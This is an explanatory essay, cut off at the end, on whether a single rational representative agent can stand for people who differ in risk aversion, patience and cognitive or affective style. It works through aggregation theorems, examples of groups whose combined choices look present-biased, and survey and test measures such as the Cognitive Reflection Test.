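# Differences in thinking style and models with one representative rational agent

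## What a representative agent is, and what thinking styles are

A representative agent is one imagined decision maker whose choices stand for those of a whole population. Representative agents are used mostly in macroeconomics, the study of whole economies. An economist writes down a problem that a single person might face, such as how many hours to work and how much of the wage to spend, solves it, and treats the solution as a description of the country. In an example from Hartley's encyclopedia entry *Representative Agent*, the agent would consume 10 percent more after a 5 percent improvement in technology, so the economist assumes that total consumption will also rise by 10 percent.

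The representative agent is almost always rational, in a narrow sense explained below. Real people differ in wealth, tastes and information, and also in how they think. Some habitually work a problem out while others go with the first answer that comes to mind, and some are far more sensitive to possible losses than others. Whether one rational agent can represent these people depends on what the modeller wants to predict and how their differences combine.

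### One small choice

A rational agent is a decision maker who has consistent preferences and beliefs and chooses the best available option according to them. Suppose someone can spend 100 this year and expects to spend 100 next year. A friend offers to take 10 now and pay back either 30 or nothing next year, depending on a coin toss. The average payment is 15.

The textbook agent scores each level of spending, c, with a number called its utility, u(c). To value a gamble, the agent multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability and adds up the results, which gives the gamble's expected utility. Benefits a year away count for somewhat less, so the agent also multiplies them by a discount factor, β, the weight on a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. The agent accepts the deal if

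u(90) + β × [½ u(130) + ½ u(100)] is greater than u(100) + β × u(100).

A common choice for u is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or the logarithm of c when γ equals 1. The number γ is relative risk aversion, which measures how strongly a person avoids risks that are proportional to their wealth or consumption. For example, if a coin toss decides whether a person spends 50 or 100, someone with γ = 0 cares only about the average and would swap the toss for a certain 75. With γ = 1 the person would settle for about 71, and with γ = 3 for about 63.

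Here is the friend's offer for three people, with spending measured in hundreds:

| Relative risk aversion (γ) | Discount factor (β) | Utility lost now | Expected utility gained next year, discounted | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.105 | 0.125 | accept |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.117 | 0.097 | decline |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.105 | 0.092 | decline |

All three are rational. One refusal comes from caution and the other from impatience, and an observer who sees only the refusals cannot tell which is which.

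### What "representative" can mean

Economists use the phrase for three different claims, and they do not always say which one they are making.

The boldest assumption used to justify a representative agent is that everyone is identical, so any one person can stand for the rest. This makes the mathematics easy but removes most of the purpose of markets, since identical people with identical possessions have no reason to trade. Kirman (1992), in *Whom or What Does the Representative Individual Represent?*, complains that such models often contain no trade at all.

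A weaker claim, which holds only under strict conditions, is that people differ but their choices add up to what one person would choose. Suppose every household, rich or poor, spends 30 percent of its income on food. Total spending on food is then 30 percent of total income, as if one household had earned and spent everything. If poor households spend 40 percent and rich ones 20, a single household can no longer represent them all, because moving income from rich to poor raises total spending on food even though total income stays the same.

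The agent may instead be a fiction that economists keep for convenience. They don't claim that people are alike or that their choices add up neatly, only that the totals behave roughly as one person's choices would. In a common version that Kirman describes, the economy sits near equilibrium, and individual buying and selling is just movement around it. A single "amoeba-like individual" who owns the one firm and consumes its output captures the economy's basic path.

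Each claim fails on different evidence. A survey showing that people think differently refutes the claim that they are identical. It does not refute the claim about sums if the differences cancel out in the total, and it is a problem for the convenient fiction only if the model gets the totals wrong. Hartley remarks that nobody has ever written an explicit defence of the technique, so a reader often has to work out from the model itself which claim its builder was making.

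### From Edgeworth to the Lucas critique

The Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet had made the "average man" a respectable idea by the middle of the nineteenth century, and economists soon used a similar one. In 1881 Francis Edgeworth defended a colleague's theory of exchange between two dealers by explaining that each was a "representative particular" who stood for a class of competitors. Kirman, who quotes the passage, points out that Edgeworth had two agents who traded with each other, whereas modern macroeconomists commonly use only one.

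In *Principles of Economics*, Alfred Marshall used a representative firm to find the normal cost of production in an industry where some businesses were growing and others dying. A struggling newcomer or an exceptionally lucky giant would give the wrong figure, so his representative firm has a fairly long life, fair success and normal management. He recommended choosing it after a broad survey of the industry, and preferably choosing more than one, which makes it closer to a well-chosen real example than to an imaginary maximiser.

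Histories usually date the representative firm to the first edition of Marshall's *Principles* in 1890, but Robbins, in *The Representative Firm* (1997, reprinting a 1928 essay), could not find it there, and *The Paradoxical Fate of the Representative Firm* (1999) dates it to 1891. Critics objected that the idea ignored important differences between firms and could not account for growth. According to Hartley's *The Origins of the Representative Agent* (1996), they drove it out of economics.

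The representative agent came back in the 1970s, and the usual explanation is an argument now known as the Lucas critique. At the time, governments judged policies with large sets of equations fitted to past data, such as one that predicted household spending from current and past income. In *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), Lucas argued that such equations could forecast the next few quarters well and still be useless for judging a new policy. The fitted numbers reflect people's decision rules, which depend on what people expect, and a change of policy changes what they should expect.

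His simplest case is a consumer who spends in proportion to "permanent income", the steady flow worth as much as all the income the consumer expects. If income changes partly for lasting reasons and partly by chance, the best forecast is an average of past incomes in which each year's weight is λ times that of the following year. An econometrician who fits spending to past incomes will describe this consumer very well. Now suppose the government announces a permanent supplement of 10 a year. The consumer knows that it is permanent, so he raises spending by 10 at once if he spends all of his permanent income. The fitted equation doesn't include the announcement, so it treats the supplement like any other fluctuation in income and predicts a first-year rise of only 10 × (1 − βλ), where β is the discount factor. With β = 0.95 and λ = 0.6, predicted spending is 4.3 above its original level in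 the first year and 6.6 above it in the second, and the increase gradually approaches 10.

The error in that example fades, but it would persist if the supplement kept growing. In other cases the error can be large. For an investment tax credit that is off for five years on average and then on for one, Lucas estimated that the effect of switching it on was about 4.5 times the conventional estimate.

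Lucas wanted economists to model the decision itself instead. They would write down what people want, what constrains them and what they expect, then solve people's decision problem again under the new policy. He assumed rational expectations, an idea he credits to John Muth, meaning that people's forecasts match, on average, what the model predicts. He did not think people immediately understand every policy, and he thought economists could predict responses only where a policy follows a rule that the public understands.

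Modeling people's decisions does not require a single agent. In one of Lucas's own examples, suppliers in many separate markets each see one local price and have to guess the general price level from it. Economists moved to a single decision maker for more practical reasons. Nobody can write down the problem of every person in a country. Clement (2009), in *We Beg to Differ*, reports the view of the economists Jonathan Heathcote, Kjetil Storesletten and Giovanni Violante that the main obstacle was technical: in the 1970s and 1980s economists had no tools for solving models in which people differ and also plan ahead. There was also a theoretical justification, since if people could insure themselves fully against private misfortune, only shocks common to everyone would matter for the economy as a whole. Kirman adds that economists wanted models with one stable equilibrium, and assumed a single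 textbook individual because a group of such individuals does not guarantee one.

Lucas's reasoning also applies to the representative agent, which economists adopted in response to it. The agent's γ and β are fitted to past totals. If they summarize a mixture of people who differ, for example in how they think, they may change when policy changes.

### Cognitive style and affective style

A cognitive style is a person's habitual way of thinking, such as a tendency to deliberate or to go with a first answer. *Unkept promises of cognitive styles* traces the concept's influence to a 1948 publication by the psychologists Herman Witkin and Solomon Asch. Part of the appeal was that no style had to be better than another, since whether it is better to deliberate or answer quickly depends on the situation. Mainstream psychologists lost interest in the late 1970s, though researchers in education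 and business did not.

The difference in thinking style most relevant to economic choice is how much people deliberate. Almost everyone can think quickly and automatically or slowly and with effort, but people differ in how often they do each. *The Sociocognitive Origins of Personal Mastery* attributes much of this difference to habit, with repetition making one mode the default.

Affective style is a person's habitual way of reacting to, regulating and using feelings when choosing. The neuroscientist Richard Davidson uses the term for differences in how strongly people react emotionally and how they regulate the reaction. For example, one person may be easily alarmed but recover quickly, while another is slow to alarm but broods for a week. People also differ in whether they treat a feeling as a reason. *Bayesian techniques for analyzing group differences in the Iowa Gambling Task* describes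 a questionnaire that asks people whether they agree that "I tend to use my heart as a guide for my actions".

Thinking style is easy to confuse with other things that make people choose differently. In the earlier example, the person with γ = 1 and β = 0.95 accepts the friend's offer. Changing any one of the following can make that person refuse.

| What differs | How it leads to a refusal |
|---|---|
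| Taste for risk | Relative risk aversion is 3 |
| Patience | The discount factor is 0.70 |
| Belief | The person thinks the coin lands heads only 40 percent of the time |
| Circumstances | The person has only 50 to spend this year, so giving up 10 hurts more |
| Cognitive ability | The person tries to work out the value of the deal and gets it wrong |
| Cognitive style | The person could work it out, but stops at the first thought, "that's 10 gone" |
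| Affective style | The idea of paying and getting nothing brings on a dread, and the dread decides |

The distinction psychologists have worked on hardest is between ability and style. Selart (2026), in *Cognitive Style Shaped by Framing*, defines ability as how well someone performs and style as how they prefer to go about it. Sternberg (2022), in *The Intelligent Attitude*, argues that people may not use an ability if they lack the attitude that goes with using it. Measures of ability and style can overlap. Among the 72 students in Selart's study, scores on a test of style and a test of intelligence had a correlation of 0.38, where 0 would mean no relation and 1 a perfect one.

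An economist might reply that thinking style is just another taste. Thinking is tiring, and someone who skips the sum because 10 is not worth the trouble is behaving rationally. That may well be right for small stakes, though it is harder to believe of someone who chooses a mortgage the same way. Even if it is right, people differ in how much they dislike effort, and the modeller still has to ask whether that variation matters for the total.

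Suppose Marta and Jonas both turn the offer down. Marta has γ = 3, does the sum and finds that the deal is not worth it. Jonas has γ = 1 and would want to accept if he thought it through, but he pictures himself paying 10 for nothing and says no. An economist who assumes that both are rational agents with β = 0.95 will conclude from the refusals that each has a γ of about 2 or more. Now the friend doubles the prize to 60. Marta redoes the sum and accepts, as she would for any prize above about 41. Jonas pictures the same loss and refuses again, so the economist must now give him a γ of nearly 4 to explain his refusal as rational caution. The economist can carry Marta's γ over to a new offer because it is a stable taste, but must change the γ assigned to Jonas whenever the offer changes.

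### The order of work

None of this shows that Jonas matters for a model of the economy. There may be few people like him, or others may err in the opposite direction. Someone building or judging a model can settle the question in steps. The first is to test aggregation, meaning whether the choices of people who differ could sum to one person's choices. If they could, there may be no need to go further. If not, the next step is to measure how people differ in cognitive and affective style. Some of the measured differences will be noise, caused by a bad morning or a careless tick on a form. The modeller has to remove this noise before looking for decision types, which are groups of people who follow the same decision rule. Otherwise noise can easily pass for an extra type.

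The next step is to look at how people respond to one another, because this affects whether a few people like Jonas make no visible difference to the total or lead others to follow them. It makes sense to choose a model only after that, whether a single agent, a few types or a whole distribution of people. The last step, and in some ways the hardest, is judging welfare. A policy that suits Marta's choices also suits Marta, but Jonas's choices are a poor guide to what he would want if he stopped to think.

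## Checking whether one agent can stand for a population

Some models only require that a population's total purchases respond to prices and total income as one shopper's would. An economist who measures γ and β on individuals and wants to put a single value of each into a model also needs people's preferences to average out to preferences of the same kind. Economists have found the exact conditions under which each requirement is met, and they are strict.

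### Adding up purchases

In 1953 the economist William Gorman worked out when total demand depends only on prices and total income, and not on who has the income. Write Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) for what person i buys with income yᵢ when prices are p. Jackson and Yariv (2018), in *The Non-Existence of Representative Agents*, put Gorman's requirement as an equation:

D(p, y₁ + … + yₙ) = D₁(p, y₁) + … + Dₙ(p, yₙ)

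This must hold for every way of dividing the income among the n people. Suppose the government takes 1 from Ana and gives it to Ben. Total income is the same as before, so total demand has to be the same too, and Ben must add to his purchases exactly what Ana cuts from hers. Since this must be true whatever Ana and Ben earn, everyone has to respond to an extra unit of income in the same way, and demand has to take the form

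Dᵢ(p, yᵢ) = aᵢ(p) + b(p) × yᵢ.

An Engel curve plots a person's purchases of a good against their income, at fixed prices. Under Gorman's condition, everyone's Engel curves for a good are parallel straight lines, with a personal intercept aᵢ and a shared slope b. Some differences in thinking style satisfy this condition. For example, someone who spends 5 a week more on impulse than a careful neighbour, at any income, has a higher line with the same slope. But if the impulsive person also spends more of each pay rise, the slopes differ, and total spending depends on who gets the rise.

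In 1961 Gorman showed what the condition requires of preferences. In essence, either everyone has the same homothetic preferences, so that at given prices a person with twice the income buys twice as much of everything, or preferences are quasi-linear, so that all extra income goes to one particular good. Blackorby, Russell and Boyce (1978), in *Estimation of Demand Systems Generated by the Gorman Polar Form*, study the general class. In it, the highest utility person i can reach with income y is Aᵢ(p) + B(p) × y, so an extra unit of income raises utility by B(p) for rich and poor alike. They note that many empirical studies of demand use preferences from this class. Because these studies assume that demand can be aggregated, their results are not evidence that it can.

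The utility function u(c) from the friend's offer is homothetic, so a population whose members had the same γ and β would pass Gorman's test, but one with different βs fails. With γ = 1, a person dividing wealth between this year and next spends the fraction 1/(1+β) of it this year, which is 51 percent if β is 0.95 and 59 percent if β is 0.70. Moving 100 from the patient person to the impatient one therefore raises this year's spending by about 7.5.

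Kirman notes that people with different homothetic preferences can still have a representative agent as long as each person's share of total income is fixed and doesn't depend on prices. If the patient person and the impatient person each always own half the wealth, together they spend 55 percent of it this year, as one person with a β of 0.82 would. But if the patient person comes to own 70 percent, they spend 53.5 percent, and the representative agent's β must be 0.87, although nobody has become more patient.

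Muellbauer (1976), in *Community Preferences and the Representative Consumer*, loosened the condition in another way by letting the representative agent's income differ from the average. This allows for nonlinear Engel curves and differences in taste. The agent's income then depends on the whole income distribution, so the economist still has to keep track of how income is distributed.

### What individual rationality guarantees

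An economist who drops Gorman's conditions and assumes only that each person is rational can say very little about total demand. Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gerard Debreu showed this in papers from the 1970s on excess demand, which is the amount of each good that people want at given prices minus the amount they already own.

Three properties of individual excess demand still hold when it is summed across people. It is continuous, so a tiny change in prices never makes it jump. It obeys Walras' law, meaning its total value is zero, because people spend exactly what their possessions are worth. And it depends only on relative prices, so doubling every price changes nothing. Individual demand also satisfies the Slutsky conditions, which Chiappori and Ekeland list in *Individual Excess Demands*, and the weak axiom of revealed preference, but total demand can violate all of these. One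 Slutsky condition is that if bread becomes more expensive and a person receives just enough money to afford the old basket, that person will not buy more bread than before. Under the weak axiom, someone who chose x when y was affordable does not choose y when x is affordable.

For example, suppose Ana and Ben each have 24 to spend in each of two weeks.

| | Week 1: bread costs 2, cheese costs 1 | Week 2: bread costs 1, cheese costs 2 |
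|---|---|---|
| Ana | 11 bread, 2 cheese | 12 bread, 6 cheese |
| Ben | 6 bread, 12 cheese | 2 bread, 11 cheese |
| Together | 17 bread, 14 cheese | 14 bread, 17 cheese |

Ana's choices are consistent because her second basket would have cost 30 in week 1, more than she had. Ben's are consistent too, since his first basket would have cost 30 in week 2. Together they have 48 each week, and either week's combined basket would have cost 45 in the other week. A single shopper who made these combined purchases would be contradicting themselves. The pair also buys more bread in the week when bread is expensive.

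The problem is much worse in general than in this example. Sonnenschein showed in *Market Excess Demand Functions* (1972) that any polynomial can be the excess demand for a good over some range of relative prices, so the curve can bend up and down any number of times. Debreu proved in 1974 that any function with the three surviving properties is the total excess demand of some population of rational people, at all prices above an arbitrarily small minimum. A market is in equilibrium where excess demand is zero, so a market whose curve bends often can have many equilibria. When it does, the economist cannot say where the economy will settle after a change in policy.

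Even when people are nearly alike, their combined demand may not behave like that of one rational agent. Mantel showed in 1976 that this can happen when everyone has homothetic preferences, and Kirman and Koch showed in 1986 that it can happen when everyone has identical preferences and almost the same income.

These theorems show that strange totals are possible, but not that they are common. To produce one, the economist has to pick a population to fit it, and real populations may be very different. In his survey, Kirman describes several results in which differences between people make the total more orderly. Augustin Cournot observed in the nineteenth century that erratic individual demand can add up to smooth total demand. If people switch abruptly from one product to another, but at different prices, the total changes gradually. Werner Hildenbrand proved in 1983 that total demand for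 each good falls as its price rises if each higher income class contains fewer people than the one below it. Kirman does not think real incomes are distributed like that, but he reports that Hildenbrand later found an empirical argument that avoids the problem.

In a 1991 example by Jean-Michel Grandmont, preferences are very spread out, and equilibrium is unique and stable even though people only have to stay within their budgets and don't have to maximise anything. So well-behaved total demand is not evidence that the individuals are rational. A mix of impulsive and careful people might be easier to model than a population of people who all calculate in nearly the same way. Kirman cautions, though, that a single agent who matched the total in Grandmont's example would not meaningfully represent the individuals.

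### Averaging preferences

Most representative-agent models start from a utility function V(x, a) rather than from demand at given prices. Here x is consumption and a is a personal characteristic such as γ or β, and the economist chooses one value of a for the whole population. Jackson and Yariv ask whether this is legitimate for at least one population whose members have different values of a.

They give each person i a weight λᵢ, for example the fraction of the population with that characteristic, with all the weights adding up to 1. A representative agent exists if there is a characteristic ā for which

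V(Σ λᵢxᵢ, ā) = Σ λᵢV(xᵢ, aᵢ)

whatever amounts x₁, …, xₙ the people consume. In words, the representative agent's utility from average consumption has to equal the average utility in the population.

Jackson and Yariv prove that one agent can stand for a population only if V(x, a) = c·x + h(a), where x is consumption, a is a personal characteristic, and c is the same for everyone. Utility must rise in a straight line with consumption, and people can differ only by a fixed amount of utility, which never affects their choices.

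One can see why by giving person i a little more to consume. Average consumption rises by λᵢ times that amount, and average utility by λᵢ times what it is worth to person i. The two sides of the equation can match only if an extra unit is worth as much to person i as to the representative agent. Now change somebody else's consumption. Average consumption changes, but person i consumes the same as before and values an extra unit the same as before. So the representative agent must also value an extra unit the same at the new average, and by the same reasoning at every average. That makes utility a straight line. The formal proof gives x to one person and y to everyone else, and boils the requirement down to

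f(λx + (1−λ)y) = f(λx) + f((1−λ)y),

which only a straight line through zero satisfies if f is continuous.

Standard utility functions all fail this test, including the one used for the friend's offer. For example, two people with identical logarithmic utility who consume 50 and 150 have the average utility of someone who consumes about 87, not their average consumption of 100. They fail Jackson and Yariv's test, but they pass Gorman's, and a single agent can accurately predict their total purchases. The failure is serious for an economist who uses the agent's utility to measure how well off people are on average, but it matters much less to one who only wants to predict totals.

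### When everyone shares the same consumption

The condition is weaker if everyone consumes the same thing, as members of a household or residents of a town with one park do. Jackson and Yariv show that a representative agent then exists for every mixture of characteristics if and only if utility has the form V(x, a) = h(a)f(x) + g(x), where x is the shared consumption, a is the personal characteristic, and h always rises or always falls with a. People can therefore differ only in how much weight they give f(x). For example, suppose a resident's utility from a park of size x is a√x − x, where a measures how much the resident likes parks and the second term is the cost. Averaging the utilities of residents with a = 2 and a = 4 gives the utility of a resident with a = 3.

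Risk aversion does not enter utility in this way. Take two people with relative risk aversion of 0.2 and 0.8 who share their consumption x and count equally. The group's relative risk aversion is

(0.2x^−0.2 + 0.8x^−0.8) / (x^−0.2 + x^−0.8).

This is an average of 0.2 and 0.8, weighted by how much each person values an extra unit of consumption. When there is little to consume, the cautious person values an extra unit far more, so that person's number gets most of the weight.

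| Shared consumption | 0.01 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group's relative risk aversion | 0.76 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

The group does not behave like any person with a constant γ. How much this matters depends on how much consumption varies. The highest and lowest consumption levels in the table differ by a factor of 10,000, but a recession that cuts consumption from 1 to 0.95 would raise the group's risk aversion only from 0.500 to 0.505.

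Differences in discount factors cause a different problem. Suppose one person has a discount factor of 0.5 and another 0.9, and the group again averages their utilities. The group's weight on a benefit is then the average of the two people's weights.

| Periods ahead | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impatient person | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Patient person | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Group | 1 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.43 |

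If the group chooses between 10 units of utility now and 13.5 next period, it takes the 10, because the later benefit is worth 13.5 × 0.70 = 9.45. If both benefits come one period later, the 10 is worth 7.0 and the 13.5 is worth 7.16, so the group prefers to wait. Neither person's preference reverses. In both cases, the impatient one takes the 10 and the patient one waits.

A representative agent can match a group in a two-period model and fail when the economist adds a third period. With two periods, a group that puts weights of 1 on a benefit now and 0.70 on a benefit next period is indistinguishable from one person with a discount factor of 0.70. But that person would put a weight of 0.49 on a benefit two periods away, and the group puts 0.53.

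Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, show that any weighted average of people with different discount factors is present-biased, meaning that it is less patient about the immediate future than about later dates. An economist who fits one agent to such a population may therefore wrongly conclude that its members are present-biased. Jackson and Yariv also prove that if a group respects unanimous preferences and its choices are time consistent, meaning that its preference between two dated rewards doesn't reverse when both are delayed equally, it must simply follow one member. Both this paper and its published version (2015) show that voting methods without a dictator lead to cycles, in which a group prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. In their laboratory experiments, one participant chose on behalf of others with different discount factors. Three quarters of the participants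 who made these choices showed a present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time consistent.

Millner and Heal (2016), in *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, object that Jackson and Yariv tacitly assume that each member's weight in the group stays the same over time. Without that assumption, a group can stick to its plans, but it has to multiply each member's weight by that member's discount factor every period and then rescale the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the weights start at one half each and after one period become 0.36 for the impatient person and 0.64 for the patient one. The group's discount factor for the next step is then 0.36 × 0.5 + 0.64 × 0.9, or about 0.76, so the group values the 13.5 at 10.2 and waits, as planned.

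Millner and Heal argue that shifting weights can be reasonable, using the example of twin sisters, Ada and Bertha, who inherit a fortune at 60. A planner gives each of them half. Ten years later, impatient Ada has spent much more of hers than Bertha. A planner who still gave them equal weight would now want to take money from Bertha and give it to Ada, while one whose weights had shifted towards Bertha as described would leave the division alone. This is a good answer to the claim that groups must be inconsistent, but it does not justify the usual representative agent, because the group's patience still changes over time, drifting towards that of its most patient member.

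### What changes when policy changes

Kirman also objects that a representative agent that matches past totals may stop matching them as soon as the government adopts a new policy. An economist who follows Lucas and solves the agent's problem again under the new policy assumes that the same agent still represents the population. That assumption may fail because many policies affect people differently, often on purpose.

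In a simple case, the patient person and the impatient person each own half of a total wealth of 100. Together they spend 55 this year, and so does a representative agent with a β of 0.82. If a tax then moves 20 from the impatient person to the patient one, the agent's wealth is still 100, so the model predicts no change in spending, but actual spending falls by 1.5. Kirman cites an example by Kupiec and Sharpe, who asked whether stricter margin requirements, which limit how much investors can borrow to buy shares, would make share prices less volatile. The requirements affect only some investors. After they take effect, one can still construct a representative agent, but it differs from the old one, so studying the old agent's reaction gives the wrong answer.

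Economists sometimes construct an agent whose best choice is the economy's current equilibrium and then use that agent to study a new policy. Kirman points out that such an agent matches the population only at that equilibrium, so the policy may move the two to different equilibria. Lucas made a similar complaint about fitted equations.

Kirman also worries about what economists can learn when a representative-agent model fails, because testing such a model tests both a theory of how people choose and the assumption that one chooser can represent everybody. In the early 1980s Hansen and Singleton rejected a standard relationship between consumption and asset prices, and Lawrence Summers remarked that they may only have rejected the representative agent. Economists also found that total consumption in the United States was smoother than the theory of permanent income seemed to imply. Some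 responded by having the representative agent make ever more elaborate forecasts, including forecasts of income changes in the very long run. Clarida instead built a model with people of different ages who each follow the theory, and it produced the observed smoothness.

A representative agent can seem to have a thinking style that nobody in the population has. The group with discount factors of 0.5 and 0.9 looks present-biased, though no member is. Marco Lippi showed that a total can appear to respond to events long past when each person reacts only to the present or the previous period, so an economist who took the agent literally would look for a long memory that no individual has. Kirman also objects to using the representative agent to judge welfare, citing an example of Jerison's in which the agent prefers one of two situations and everyone in the population prefers the other.

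### Insurance and approximation

The best reply to these objections is that markets themselves may aggregate people's preferences. Markets are complete if people can insure against every risk, including, as Cochrane (2023) puts it, the risk of losing their job. In 1982 George Constantinides showed that when markets are complete, a representative agent exists who matches market prices even if individuals' preferences differ. This does not contradict Jackson and Yariv, because the agent's utility function may be of a different kind from the individuals'. The agent also has to match only efficient divisions of consumption, where nobody can gain without someone else losing.

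In *Representative Consumer's Risk Aversion and Efficient Risk-Sharing Rules*, Hara and Kuzmics (2004) construct a representative agent for one period. Every efficient division of total consumption maximises some weighted sum of people's utilities, Σ λᵢuᵢ(xᵢ). The representative agent's utility from a total x is the largest value this sum can take when x is divided among them. If markets are complete, the weights depend on what each person initially owned.

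Hara and Kuzmics use a result of Robert Wilson's about risk tolerance, which for a person with a constant γ is consumption divided by γ. The representative agent's risk tolerance is the sum of everyone's. So the agent's relative risk aversion is total consumption divided by Σ(xᵢ/γᵢ). Here it is for two people with equal weights and γs of 1 and 3, who divide consumption efficiently:

| Total consumption | Consumed by the person with γ = 1 | Consumed by the person with γ = 3 | Representative agent's relative risk aversion |
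|---|---|---|---|
| 0.625 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 2.14 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.50 |
| 10 | 8 | 2 | 1.15 |

The bolder person takes on most of the risk, gaining more in good times and losing more in bad ones. That person's share of the total rises as the total grows, so the representative agent becomes less cautious even though each person's γ is constant. Hara and Kuzmics conclude that the representative's attitude to risk may be unlike that of any individual. Leisen (2020) finds that if the economy's volatility varies randomly, people with different constant γs do not aggregate to an agent with a constant γ.

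Redistribution also changes the representative agent. If total consumption stays at 2 but wealth is redistributed until the less risk-averse person consumes 80 percent of the total, the agent's relative risk aversion falls from 1.50 to 1.15. Complete markets therefore resolve Kirman's first objection, that a single agent need not exist, but his warning about policies that redistribute wealth still applies.

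Markets are not complete. Few people, for example, can insure their future wages. Cochrane replies that all economic theorems rest on false assumptions, and what matters is how false they are. He also describes a more flexible representative agent, whose utility depends on how consumption is spread across people as well as on its total. In a model by Constantinides and Darrell Duffie, for instance, the value of the stock market depends on how unequal people's consumption is. This approach keeps a single agent but loses much of the convenience, because the economist must also predict inequality.

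An approximate representative agent is often good enough. In the last table, a recession that cut total consumption from 2 to 1.9 would raise the agent's relative risk aversion only from 1.50 to 1.52. Nobody can measure risk aversion that precisely, so an economist studying ordinary recessions could fix it at 1.50. In *Approximate Aggregation under Uncertainty*, Polemarchakis, Selden and colleagues (1986) proved that an approximate representative agent exists in a broader setting, provided that people hold the same beliefs and that prices do not affect how income is distributed. According to Debortoli and Gali (2024), early business-cycle models in which people differ tended to support using a single agent, but in recent years a number of researchers have challenged this, even for studying fluctuations in the whole economy.

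Polemarchakis and colleagues, like Hara and Kuzmics, assume that everyone maximises expected utility and agrees on the probabilities. Differences in thinking style can violate both assumptions. Marta, who does the calculation, has a risk tolerance that an economist can add to other people's. Jonas turns down the friend's offer at any prize, so he has no fixed γ and no risk tolerance to add. If he also overestimates the chance of losing, he and Marta don't share beliefs either. If only a few people are like Jonas, an approximate representative agent may still be close enough, but economists would have to measure how many there are.

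## Measuring cognitive style

Jonas refuses the friend's offer without working it out. A modeller who wants to know how many people are like him can ask people how they usually think, or give them a problem and see what they do. Asking is easy and covers a person's general habits, but it only works if people know those habits and will admit to them. A test doesn't depend on self-knowledge, but someone can think hard and still get the answer wrong, so a low score may reflect ability instead of style.

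### Asking people how they think

The psychologists John Cacioppo and Richard Petty introduced the Need for Cognition scale in 1982 to measure how much people engage in and enjoy thinking. The usual version has 18 statements, and people rate how well each one describes them. *Decision-making preferences for intuition, deliberation, friends or crowds* (2025) includes a statement that begins "I would rather do something that requires little thought", and agreeing with it lowers a person's score.

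A low score shows that someone dislikes hard thinking, but not what they do instead. They might trust their gut, copy a neighbour or put the decision off. The Rational-Experiential Inventory partly addresses this by measuring analytical and intuitive thinking on separate scales. Each scale has 12 statements, which people rate from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). *Determinants of judgment and decision making quality* (Ayal, Rusou and colleagues, 2015) gives "I have a logical mind" as an example from the analytical scale. On the intuitive scale, people rate whether they can usually rely on their gut feelings when it comes to trusting others.

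Intuition and deliberation are measured on separate scales, and scores on the two were almost uncorrelated in two studies of students. The correlation was −0.008 among the 81 students whom Ayal and colleagues tested, and −0.078 among the 98 students in *Time Is Money* (Krava, Ayal and Hochman, 2021). If intuition and deliberation were opposites, as most people would call them, the correlation would be close to −1. Careless answers can't explain the result, because students who agreed with one statement on a scale tended to agree with the others on it. The result fits the theory of the psychologist Seymour Epstein, who argued that people have two independent systems for handling information. A person can rely on both, for example by comparing flats in a spreadsheet for weeks and then choosing the one that felt like home, or on neither.

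A modeller who places people on a single line from intuitive to deliberate therefore treats someone who does a lot of both like someone who does little of either, which may be a mistake. When Krava and colleagues gave students financial decisions, such as whether to pay for a trip in instalments or take out a loan, neither scale predicted good answers by itself, but students who scored high on both tended to do better. The result needs repeating because the statistical procedure kept whichever predictors fitted best, which makes chance findings more likely.

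### Testing whether people check their answers

*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) introduced the three-question Cognitive Reflection Test. In the first question, a bat and a ball together cost $1.10, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and people have to work out the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents, but the answer that comes to mind is 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents, the bat would cost $1.10 and the two together would cost $1.20, which is too much. If the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, so 2x + 1.00 = 1.10 and x = 0.05.

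The arithmetic is easy, and Frederick argues that the hard part is noticing that 10 cents is wrong. Nearly everyone who avoids that answer gets the right one. Some people wrote 10 cents, crossed it out and put 5, but nobody did the reverse. People who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 percent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 percent, presumably because they had noticed the tempting wrong answer. People also do much better on a similar problem with no tempting answer, in which a banana and a bagel cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more.

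The other two questions also have tempting wrong answers. If 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes, 100 machines make 100 widgets in 5 minutes, but the tempting answer is 100 minutes. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, it covers half the lake on day 47, but the tempting answer is day 24.

Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, mostly American students. A third got no question right and 17 percent got all three. The average ranged from 0.57 at the University of Toledo to 2.18 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. He then compared the choices of the lowest and highest scorers:

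| Choice | Scored 0 | Scored 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for $3,800 next month instead of taking $3,400 this month | 35% | 60% |
| Take a 75 percent chance of winning $200 over a sure $100 | 19% | 38% |
| Take a 75 percent chance of losing $200 over a sure loss of $100 | 54% | 31% |
| Wait for a longer massage instead of a shorter one sooner | 28% | 27% |

The low scorers were cautious about gains and willing to gamble to avoid losses. Psychologists had treated this reversal as a general feature of human choice, but the high scorers didn't show it. An economist who fitted one agent to everyone would find a mild reversal that describes neither group.

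High scorers were more patient only in some choices. They were much more willing than low scorers to wait a month for $3,800 instead of taking $3,400 now, which is an excellent return. They were only slightly more willing to wait ten years for a larger sum, and no more willing to wait for a massage. Frederick suggests that reflection helps people notice good reasons to wait when they exist. Inflation and the risk that the payer defaults are good reasons to take money now instead of in ten years, but they hardly justify refusing an extra $400 next month. So it would be too simple to model reflective people only as having a higher β.

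Most of these choices were hypothetical, and students are not representative of a country's population. In *Are Risk Aversion and Impatience Related to Cognitive Ability?* (2009), Dohmen, Falk and colleagues used real money and a representative sample of about 1,000 German adults, whom interviewers visited at home. They measured cognitive ability instead of reflection, using two 90-second tests. In one, people matched symbols to digits, and in the other they named as many animals as they could.

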